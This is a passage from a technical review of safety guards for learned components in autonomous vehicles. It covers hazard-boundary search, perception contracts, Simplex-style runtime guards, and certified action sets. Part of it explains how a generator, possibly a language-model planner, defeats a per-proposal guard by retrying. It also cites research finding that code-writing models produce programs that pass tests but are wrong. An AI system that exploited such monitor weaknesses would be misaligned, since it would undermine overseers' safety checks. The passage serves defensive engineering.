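The search method of Sharifi and colleagues, MLCSHE, is a cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm. It breeds scenarios and component behaviours as two separate populations, but can judge them only in combination. Each round has four steps:

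1. The algorithm combines every scenario with a few selected behaviours, and every behaviour with a few selected scenarios.
2. The simulator runs each new pair and records whether it was safe.
3. The algorithm calculates the fitness of all pairs so far and gives each scenario and each behaviour the best value among its pairs.
4. It selects parents, mixes and mutates them to produce the next generation, and updates the small archive of partners for the next round. The archive contains the best individual and some random ones that differ enough from it and from each other.

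In these simulations, the algorithm replaces the learned component, generating outputs and feeding them to the rest of the vehicle. The result should therefore apply to any version of the component, including later ones. Engineers could use it to build a guard that intervenes near the boundary.

Sharifi and colleagues tried the method on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The component they studied was Pylot's obstacle detector, and the system was required to keep the car at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front, a distance small enough to allow for queues at traffic lights. Seven elements described a scenario: the road's curve and length, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. Each invented obstacle had eleven parameters: its label, the times at which it appeared and disappeared, and four coordinates for its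 box at each of those times. The software computed the boxes in between by linear interpolation. Each scenario was paired with up to two invented obstacles, which gave 29 dimensions in total.

The team compared MLCSHE with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm that evolved whole pairs in one population. Each search was limited to 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each and used a threshold of 10%. The team ran every method ten times, which took more than 1,800 hours of computing in all. The table shows the average number of distinct pairs that each method found near the boundary. Two pairs counted as distinct if they differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

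| Fitness below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

No method found a pair with a fitness below 0.01. A fitness that low would require the whole confidence interval to lie within 0.9 percentage points of the threshold. An interval that narrow takes more than 4,000 simulations in a single neighbourhood at 95% confidence, over three times the entire budget.

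The genetic algorithm did better at 0.03, apparently because it concentrates on one area. MLCSHE's lead is statistically weak at 0.05 (p = 0.049) but clear from 0.10 upwards. The genetic algorithm soon levelled off, while MLCSHE was still finding new pairs when the budget ran out. The comparison may favour MLCSHE somewhat, since the team tuned MLCSHE's settings on two benchmark problems but took the genetic algorithm's from the literature. The counts measure how many different places on the boundary each method reached. Nobody knows how many each missed, which is the larger gap in the evidence.

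### Perception contracts

The search produces a list of points, which is hard to turn into a requirement. A perception contract is a general rule that specifies which outputs the perception component may produce for each true state of the vehicle. If a car is 0.3 metres left of its lane's centre, the contract might allow any estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 metres.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for a contract, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the component's real output lies in the allowed set in every state and environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever allowed output the controller receives. The paper proves that a system with such a contract meets its safety requirement if the contract covers every state the system can reach.

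The set therefore separates harmful errors from harmless ones, which makes offline test results relevant to safety. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from the requirement that a car stay in its lane. They centred each set on the typical output of a lane-detection network, then made it as large as the requirement allowed. A program checker confirmed that the car stayed safe with any output from the sets. The real network's outputs fell within the sets more than 90% of the time under some conditions, but much less often in parts of the state space.

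Correctness can be a matter of proof because the controller and the vehicle's motion have known equations. Conformance depends on how a camera and a network respond to light and weather, so engineers can only estimate it from samples. Li and colleagues use a standard statistical bound. If a share q of n random samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least:

q − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

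Engineers need about 23,000 samples to be 99% sure that the true share is no more than one percentage point below the measured share. The samples also have to come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

Li and colleagues applied the method to an automated landing system that guides an aircraft to the runway from 2,300 metres out. When a proof failed, their algorithm narrowed the range of conditions until the proof succeeded or the algorithm found a counterexample. It identified a low sun as one condition that could make the landing unsafe, which helps in setting the operational design domain. But even if 99% of outputs conform, the proof does not cover the other 1%, which may all occur on the same approach into the sun.

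Later work tries to tie the proof more closely to the real system. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate step that checks whether the guarantee still holds in the deployment environment. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that generates the possible observations in each state. Its proofs cover that model, so they apply to the real camera only as far as the model resembles it.

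### Assuming the riskiest state

A contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle on the road doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead estimates the possible error from the perceived value, so that the controller can allow for it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, take all the true states that could have produced the current output and pass the riskiest one to the controller. If the network estimates a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead, but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22 metres.

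Miao and colleagues prove that a system that starts in a safe state will remain safe under three assumptions:

- The true state is always among the states considered.
- The controller would keep the vehicle safe if perception were perfect.
- Engineers can rank states by risk so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

They tested the method in CARLA on a cruise control system that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. They learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs, collected in three hours of driving. Combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather did, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those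 45 safe. These runs took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the improvement did not come simply from driving very slowly.

The first assumption held for 91.2% of the test data, and Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where it did not. The result also depended on the steering controller. The correction made 6 of 15 scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. The third controller therefore stayed safe in every combination of track and weather where another failed, using the same networks and the same correction.

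The third assumption is hard to satisfy. A car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge may be equally at risk, but they need opposite steering, so no single ranking fits both. Braking raises a similar problem. The test counted only lane departures and collisions with the car ahead as unsafe, but if ghost braking is also a hazard, assuming the shortest possible gap is no longer the cautious choice.

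### How far to trust the boundary

A hazard boundary found in a simulator can only be as accurate as the simulator. The 2021 comparison of offline and closed-loop tests also matched 92 simulated image sequences with similar real ones. For two of the steering networks, the average errors on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs, but for the third this was true in only 66%. Developers therefore have to check the images for each model separately. Image quality matters less for MLCSHE, which generates the detector's outputs itself, but the physics matters a great deal, because friction directly affects whether a car stops 1.5 metres short of the one in front. Aich and colleagues note that simulators simplify friction and momentum and that CARLA has no potholes or uneven brick roads.

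Real detectors may never show some of the invented behaviours. Sharifi and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the vehicle will never reach that part of the space. That is true for a guard that only compares the current situation with known unsafe ones. However, the search still runs simulations of these behaviours, and they count towards the unsafe share of a neighbourhood, so they can shift the estimated boundary for realistic behaviours nearby. Missing behaviours that real detectors do show may be a worse problem. An invented obstacle appears once, moves in a straight line across the image and disappears, so the search can hardly represent a detector that repeatedly loses and finds the same car.

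The boundary depends on the rest of the vehicle, but not on a particular version of the detector. If engineers changed the tracker in the stopped-car example to remember objects for twice as long, a harmless run of misses might become dangerous, or a dangerous one harmless. Such changes can have a large effect, as the results for the three cruise controllers show. Sharifi and colleagues tested only one driving system, Pylot, in city traffic, so their boundary points hold for Pylot as it was then. After a change to the planner, engineers would have to repeat the search, which took about two and a half days per run with two simulations at a time.

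## Guards and fallbacks that contain the component

Most safety concepts add a guard and a fallback to the learned component to limit the harm its errors can cause. The component can then be wrong quite often, as long as the guard reacts in time and the fallback brings the system to a safe state.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

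- A high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally runs the system. Engineers do not have to verify it.
- A simpler controller, which engineers have verified, does the job less well but can keep the system safe.
- A decision module, which they have also verified, connects one controller or the other to the motors and brakes.

The system repeats the same steps in every control cycle, which lasts from a few milliseconds to about a tenth of a second:

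1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where that command would take the system by the next cycle.
3. If the simpler controller could still recover the system from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the simpler controller takes over and keeps control until the system is well clear of danger.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system on the F-16 fighter that takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

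The main attraction of a guard for a learned component is that the safety proof does not depend on how the high-performance controller works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the controller it supervises.

The proof depends on the guard running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system is safe only if the decision module and the simpler controller both execute in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the neural network, a crash of that operating system disables the protection as well as the network.

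### Recoverable states

The decision module has to switch to the simpler controller before anything has visibly gone wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy all safety limits at this moment. Recoverable states are the admissible ones from which the simpler controller can keep the system recoverable at every later moment. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

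For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance. The state is recoverable if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and d the distance to the obstacle. The term v·t is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and v²/(2a) is the distance it covers while braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 10 metres plus 33.3 metres, or 43.3 metres in all. If the learned controller is still in charge at 43 metres, a collision is already unavoidable.

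Waiting until exactly 43.3 metres is also too late, because the decision module checks only once per cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the learned controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time. The car would be closer and faster at the next check, so the module has to switch if fewer than about 46.5 metres remain. Engineers commonly add this margin by shrinking the recoverable set according to how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts.

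The same formula gives a top speed. If the guard is certain to detect any obstacle at 50 metres, the car must be able to stop within 50 metres:

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 50, so v ≤ −3 + √609 ≈ 21.7 m/s

The limit is about 78 km/h (21.7 m/s). At higher speeds, an obstacle may already be too close for the vehicle to stop in time when the guard first detects it, whatever the switching rule. A detection range of only 25 metres would lower the limit to 14.6 m/s, and a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s² would lower it to 15.9 m/s. Doubling the reaction time to one second has a smaller effect, lowering the limit to 19.2 m/s.

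Few systems have such a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding the recoverable set. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which makes the run-time check very fast but usually leaves out many recoverable states. The F-16 system instead simulates the recovery manoeuvre during flight and checks whether it would clear the terrain. This works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

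A more cautious guard calculates every state the vehicle might reach. The one in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to a backup controller when any of those states touches an obstacle or a place another vehicle might reach. Recovery may also have a deadline, and Adhikary and Dey write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) that existing designs for backup controllers do not account for one.

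### What a guard checks

The original Simplex architecture checks the physical state of the whole system, such as its position and speed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that a guard can also react to unfamiliar inputs, the network's internal activations or its output. Each kind of check misses different errors.

| What the guard checks | Example | An error it can miss |
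|---|---|---|
| The input | SMIRK rejects images unlike its training data | The network misclassifies an image that looks familiar |
| The model's internal state | The guard looks for unusual activations or high estimated uncertainty | The network is wrong with high confidence |
| The output | The guard rejects a steering command that is too large or arrives late | The output is plausible and wrong, such as "no pedestrian" |
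| The physical state | The guard compares speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle | The guard's own sensors do not pick up the obstacle |

Checks on the input, the internal state and the output look for signs that the component may be wrong. They can give early warning, but they also react to errors that would have done no harm. A check on the physical state ignores harmless errors because it reacts only when the system approaches a hazard, but this leaves the fallback little room to act.

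The value of a check also depends on what the system does after rejecting an input. SMIRK does not brake when it rejects an image, so its input check can prevent ghost braking but does not protect a pedestrian whom the network has missed.

### Switching, blending and correcting

A Simplex guard replaces the whole command, whereas a safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. If a learned planner commands 23 m/s on a road where the stopping distance limits speed to 21.7 m/s, a filter passes on 21.7 m/s, while a Simplex guard would hand control to the braking controller.

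Many filters use a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize |u − u_des|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_des is the command from the learned controller, u is the command the filter sends on, and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and the condition allows almost any command. Near the edge it lets h fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all.

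Sources disagree about whether switching or filtering is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, in which control jumps rapidly back and forth, wearing out the machinery and disturbing passengers. They recommend filters as a smoother alternative. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) attribute chatter to filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both problems are real, but the one in switching can be remedied simply by having the guard return control only when the system is well inside the recoverable set, or only after a person approves.

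Jäger and colleagues raise two stronger objections to filters. For many nonlinear systems, the optimization may not finish within the control cycle, or may have no solution when several constraints conflict. Finding a valid function h for such systems is still an open problem when the motors and brakes have limits.

Blending gradually shifts the weight from the learned controller's command to the simpler controller's, but the average of two good commands can be a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command may lead straight into it.

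### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex guards for two real machines. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) separated the neural network from the guard. The network ran under Linux in one virtual machine, with no direct access to the motors. The guard and the simpler controller ran in the other and handled the motors and the safety-related sensors.

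One machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep the pole at the arm's end upright. Its state consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The learned controller was a small network with 769 parameters, and the fallback was a standard linear controller.

Nesti and colleagues approximated the fallback's recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix they calculated in advance. The guard uses xᵀPx as an instability index. It switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only after the index falls below 0.1. In one test, a push set the pole swinging, the network made the swing worse, and the fallback brought the pole back.

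The guard ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's outputs were up to date, because they took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive and the control cycle was 4 milliseconds long.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guard checks only the current state and does not predict the next one, so a single bad command could in theory push the pole beyond recovery between two checks. They left out the prediction to save computing time and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. When they simulated the fallback from points on the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, it recovered every time. Such a failure is therefore unlikely for a pendulum, but the simulations do not rule it out.

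The other machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. Its network received three distances from a lidar (a laser distance sensor) and returned a speed and a turning rate. No equation described every unsafe situation, so the guard used three zones around the rover. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue. The speed caps work like a filter, and the stop works like a Simplex switch.

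Nesti and colleagues tested the zones in three ways:

- They commanded a speed close to the rover's maximum of about 3 m/s towards a wall, and the rover stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The guard triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, which the network's design otherwise limits to 1 m/s. The guard capped the speed several times, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

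They tuned the zones by experiment and made the side zones smaller than the stopping distance at full speed would require, because larger ones would have constantly stopped the rover in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 m/s. The guard therefore depended on a property of the component it was supposed to contain, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover passed the test, but a safety concept would have to impose the speed limit outside the network.

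### Building the recoverable set at run time

A recoverable set that has to cover every situation is small, so the guard intervenes more often than necessary. In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues published a method that does the slow calculations in advance and selects the relevant results at run time. They tested it on a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. The distance the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends.

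Their method has three steps:

1. Before the robot drives, software finds a small region around the path in which the fallback is stable on every permitted bend.
2. The software divides the possible errors in position and heading into cells. For each range of bends, it records the cells from which the fallback is certain to reach the small region without leaving the one-metre limit.
3. While the robot drives, the guard estimates how the path ahead bends and combines only the cell lists for those bends. A state counts as recoverable if it appears on all of them.

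Jäger and colleagues also used two fallback controllers. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. The learned controller's command went through if either fallback could handle the resulting state. They chose the two fallbacks from 24 candidates, each taking about 100 minutes to verify on a laptop.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. The robot stayed within one metre of the path in all 4,000 runs, although the guard checked only one cycle of 0.05 seconds ahead. With both fallbacks available, the guard switched when the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single fallbacks.

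The physical robot behaved very differently. The table gives the combined totals for both fallbacks on circular paths of three sizes, again with deliberate steering faults.

| How far the guard looked ahead | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 12 | 8 | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 16 | 9 | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 43 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 24 | 0 | 0.58 m |

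The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues compensated with a longer lookahead and chose its distance by experiment. The robot's safety at 0.75 seconds therefore depends on test results as well as the proof.

They then let a neural network, trained on a human operator's driving, steer the robot along an urban test track, with the guard looking 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the guard intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so the extra computing easily fits within the 50-millisecond cycle. Engineers still have to find out why the worst case is almost 150 times the average.

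### A guard for perception

The pendulum's guard reads the joint angles from sensors, but an emergency brake has no comparable sensor for pedestrians. If the brake's guard takes its list of obstacles from the neural network, it will miss every pedestrian that the network misses. The guard therefore needs its own way of detecting obstacles, one that engineers can verify.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) made this feasible by giving the guard a much simpler task than the network's. To avoid a collision, the guard needs only the distance to an object, with a known maximum error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not have to identify the object as a person or a truck. In the four fatal crashes they reviewed that had public investigation reports, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

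Their guard uses Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm with no learned parts. It follows the laser points upwards from the road and measures the slope between each point and the next. A sudden change of more than 10 degrees means that the beam has hit an obstacle. Since this is plain geometry, the group could work out which obstacles the algorithm must detect, an analysis they first published in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). The result has the form

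y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar's beam angles and mounting height. The algorithm always detects an obstacle that satisfies this inequality, under three conditions:

- The laser beams return from the first solid surface they meet. Fog, dust and unusually reflective or transparent surfaces can break this condition.
- The obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it. For one of their lidars, this means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
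- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. Objects very close to the car need additional sensors.

The guard compares the obstacles it detects with those the network detects. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop, the guard brakes. The guard also uses the stopping-distance formula to limit the car's speed. In the simulated car, this limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which implies guaranteed detection at only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The lidar may well detect cars further away, but the proof does not cover those detections.

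The limit is also slightly too high because it assumes a computing delay of 10 milliseconds. Bansal and colleagues measured worst cases of 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 milliseconds for the steps after it, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s, before adding the wait for the next lidar scan. Bad weather lowers it far more. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The car could then drive at about 12 m/s in haze and less than 4 m/s in dense fog, so the operational design domain has to exclude fog or require the car to slow down to match.

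Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that the self-driving company Waymo recorded on real roads. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They blamed inaccurate labels in 153 cases, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two. They concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles. This is encouraging, but many of the obstacles are the same objects in successive images, and the scenes do not include the weather in which the guarantee fails to hold.

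They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. In some runs, they hid this vehicle from the learned system's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the guarded car had the same outcomes as a car that braked from the start. Above that speed, the guarded car collided more often.

The guarantee covers one hazard, failing to brake for a stationary obstacle. It does not cover obstacles moving towards the car, or the steps that remove noise and group the laser points after the algorithm has separated them from the road. It also does not cover false alarms. The proof treats braking as always safe, but ghost braking was one of the two hazards in the SMIRK analysis, so a manufacturer would need a separate argument that the guard does not cause ghost braking too often.

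The guard also stops intervening once the network detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other vehicles, and the guard cannot determine which is worse.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection guarantee to air taxis.

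### Letting the guard use learned outputs

A guard without lane data may brake for a vehicle parked beside the road. A neural network could supply that data, but designers normally keep learned outputs out of a guard because an error could otherwise disable both the component and its protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) sets out conditions under which a guard may use learned outputs.

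They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread along it. The graph has no loops, and all paths end in a single function, such as the planner. Whether the guard may use a learned function depends on how that function is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

| Connection to the obstacle detector | Example | May the guard use its output? |
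|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path of arrows between them in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: a path leads to the detector | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could disable both the detector and the guard |
| Downstream: a path leads from the detector | Planning | Not covered, because it would create a loop |

The central theorem concerns a guard that uses only independent functions. If the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector is correct, the probability of an unsafe result is zero, as in Perception Simplex. The theorem assumes that the guard's own detection works within its proven limits.

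When lane detection also fails, neither design has a guarantee, but their risks differ. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the guard. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both functions fail | Example |
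|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

The added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues claim, only if lane faults rarely mislead the guard. They also argue that the design introduces no new failure modes because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, but this is hard to accept. If the network misses a parked car and also places it in the wrong lane, Perception Simplex would brake, while the new guard might only ease off the accelerator.

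How often both functions fail together is therefore crucial, and functions that meet the definition of independence can still do so. The definition requires only that neither function uses the other's output, so both can rely on the same camera. In the experiments, one end-to-end network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so a low sun could cause errors in both at once.

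The measured gains come from small tests in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. The new guard brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Each design drove ten times past an undetected obstacle close to its lane, and no car collided. The car with Perception Simplex completed the route only once, because its guard usually braked to a halt, while the car with the new guard completed it seven times. The unguarded car always finished, in about 10.5 seconds, compared with about 15 for the guarded cars. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car hit it every time, while both guarded cars always stopped, which ended the run.

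In Synergistic Simplex, the guard can also send information the other way. When it rejects a plan, it can give the planner the obstacle's location so that the planner can try again before the car brakes. The network in CARLA could not accept this input, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car steered around the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both directions together in one vehicle.

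## What a guard can guarantee and what it costs

A guard is meant to let engineers retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the safety proof. This matters because new versions of a network appear much faster than anyone can reassess them. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which a guard allows this, and found that one common way of building a guard does not meet them. They call whatever proposes the actions a generator, which may be a trained controller, a language model that plans or a search algorithm.

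### How retries defeat a guard

Suppose a guard tests each proposed path separately and wrongly admits 5% of the bad ones. When it rejects a path, the planner proposes another, and this continues until a path gets through. If all the proposals are bad and the guard's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of k proposals is

1 − (1 − α)^k

where α is the error rate for a single proposal. With α = 0.05, this is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner does not have to be malicious. It only has to keep trying, which is how developers normally use such planners.

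The probability depends on how the guard's errors are related. If one wrong distance measurement affects all the tests equally, the probability stays at 5% regardless of the number of tries. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the probability after k tries is k times α, which reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Wan and colleagues therefore conclude only that an error rate for single proposals does not apply to a system that retries.

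The example also assumes that all the planner's proposals are bad. If half were good and the guard admitted all of those, the planner would end up with a bad path in just under 5% of cases, however many proposals it made. But a safety case that is independent of the planner cannot assume that any proposals are good.

Language models that write code show a similar effect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined models that keep writing new versions of a program until one passes its tests. The more attempts a model made, the larger the share of programs that passed but were wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) extends this work with a model of correlated errors.

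### Certifying a set of actions

The remedy is for the guard to determine, independently of what the generator proposes, the whole set of actions it would accept. Wan and colleagues call an action viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over. The relevant error rate is then the probability that the set contains at least one non-viable action.

They prove that this equals the highest probability with which any generator could get a non-viable action past the guard, because the worst possible generator succeeds exactly when the set contains such an action. The proof covers even a generator that has access to the true state of the world and can retry without limit.

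If a car has the reaction time and braking used earlier (0.5 seconds and 6 m/s²), and its guard can only locate an obstacle to between 40 and 50 metres away, the guard certifies every speed up to 19.1 m/s, the limit for 40 metres. As long as the true distance is in that range, all of these speeds are safe, and the planner can submit any number of them without adding risk.

The guarantee also requires that nothing bypass the guard. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, and otherwise engages the fallback. The generator must have no connection to the brakes or motors except through the guard, and nothing it reports about itself may enlarge the set. For example, a guard that skips its check when the network is very confident would let through any unsafe proposal the network was very confident about. The rover of Nesti and colleagues did not fully meet this condition,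 because a new network with a higher speed limit could make the guard's zones too small.

With these conditions in place, Wan and colleagues derive a bound for a run of T decisions:

P(violation) ≤ Σα_t + η

- P(violation) is the probability that the system breaks its safety requirement at any time during the run.
- α_t is an upper limit on the probability that the set certified at decision t contains a non-viable action, whatever happened before. Σ adds these limits over all T decisions.
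- η is the probability that the design-time proof fails, for instance because the road is more slippery than the engineers assumed and the fallback cannot stop the car in time.

No term in the bound involves the generator, so the bound is unchanged even if someone replaces the generator mid-run. However, the sum grows quickly. A guard that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so with α_t at one in a million, the bound is 3.6% per hour, plus η.

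A second form of the bound suits guards that first estimate a range of possible states and then calculate which actions are viable in all of them:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is outside the estimated range at any time during the run, and ε_t is the probability that the guard miscalculates the set at decision t. If the calculation is deterministic and engineers have shown it to be correct, every ε_t is zero. The bound is then Γ + η, so state estimation is the only part of the running system that needs a statistical argument.

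That argument is hard to make, because the range has to contain all parts of the state at once. If a state has 13 quantities, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time. The range also has to be correct throughout the run. In tests, the ranges in Miao and colleagues' cruise control missed the true state often enough that a long drive would very probably include a miss. Finally, the range has to be valid for every generator. If engineers calibrated it on drives with the old planner, it may fail when a new planner takes the car into situations the old one avoided.

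The theorem assumes a single guard between the generator and the machinery, so separate guards for steering and braking would need a new analysis. It also does not apply to learned functions inside the guard. If the guard takes its list of obstacles from a neural network, retraining that network can change Γ, and engineers have to revise the safety case. Engineers can therefore replace learned planners and controllers more freely than learned perception models.

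### Situations the sensors cannot tell apart

Imagine a car on a motorway approaching a cardboard box that is either empty or full of bricks. Driving on is acceptable if the box is empty and dangerous if it is full, but the box looks the same from outside. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for such cases:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In this example, α is the probability that the guard certifies a non-viable action when the box is full. β is the probability that it does not let the car drive on when the box is empty. δ measures how much the sensor data differ between the two situations, from 0 if the guard cannot tell them apart at all to 1 if it always can.

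Because the guard decides from the sensor data alone, its probability of allowing the car to drive on can differ by at most δ between empty and non-empty boxes. Suppose it may make the dangerous error, allowing the car to drive on when the box is not empty, in at most 1% of such cases. If δ is 0, it must then refuse to drive on for at least 99% of empty boxes. If a radar gave some information about the contents and raised δ to 0.3, the guard would still have to refuse for at least 69%.

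This limit applies to every possible decision rule, so a better algorithm cannot get around it. More measurements help only if the two situations produce different data. In a standard model with Gaussian noise, the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements, and it stays at zero if no measurement distinguishes the situations.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without resolving the ambiguity. Designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by using the car only on a closed track that staff keep clear. The guard can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving into an empty lane. Or it can hand over to the fallback, which must also be safe in both situations. Full braking, for example, would be unsafe if a truck were following closely. Where standards allow some risk, as they do for road vehicles,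 designers can also tolerate a small α.

### Measuring safety and availability

Because a guard can err in both directions, a single score is not enough to judge it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. In their simplest form, each is a share of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share where the component is wrong and the guard rejects its output.
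- Residual hazard is the share where the component is wrong and the guard accepts its output.
- Availability cost, also called availability loss, is the share where the component is right and the guard rejects its output.

The following invented results for 1,000 images show how to calculate them.

| | Guard accepts | Guard rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |

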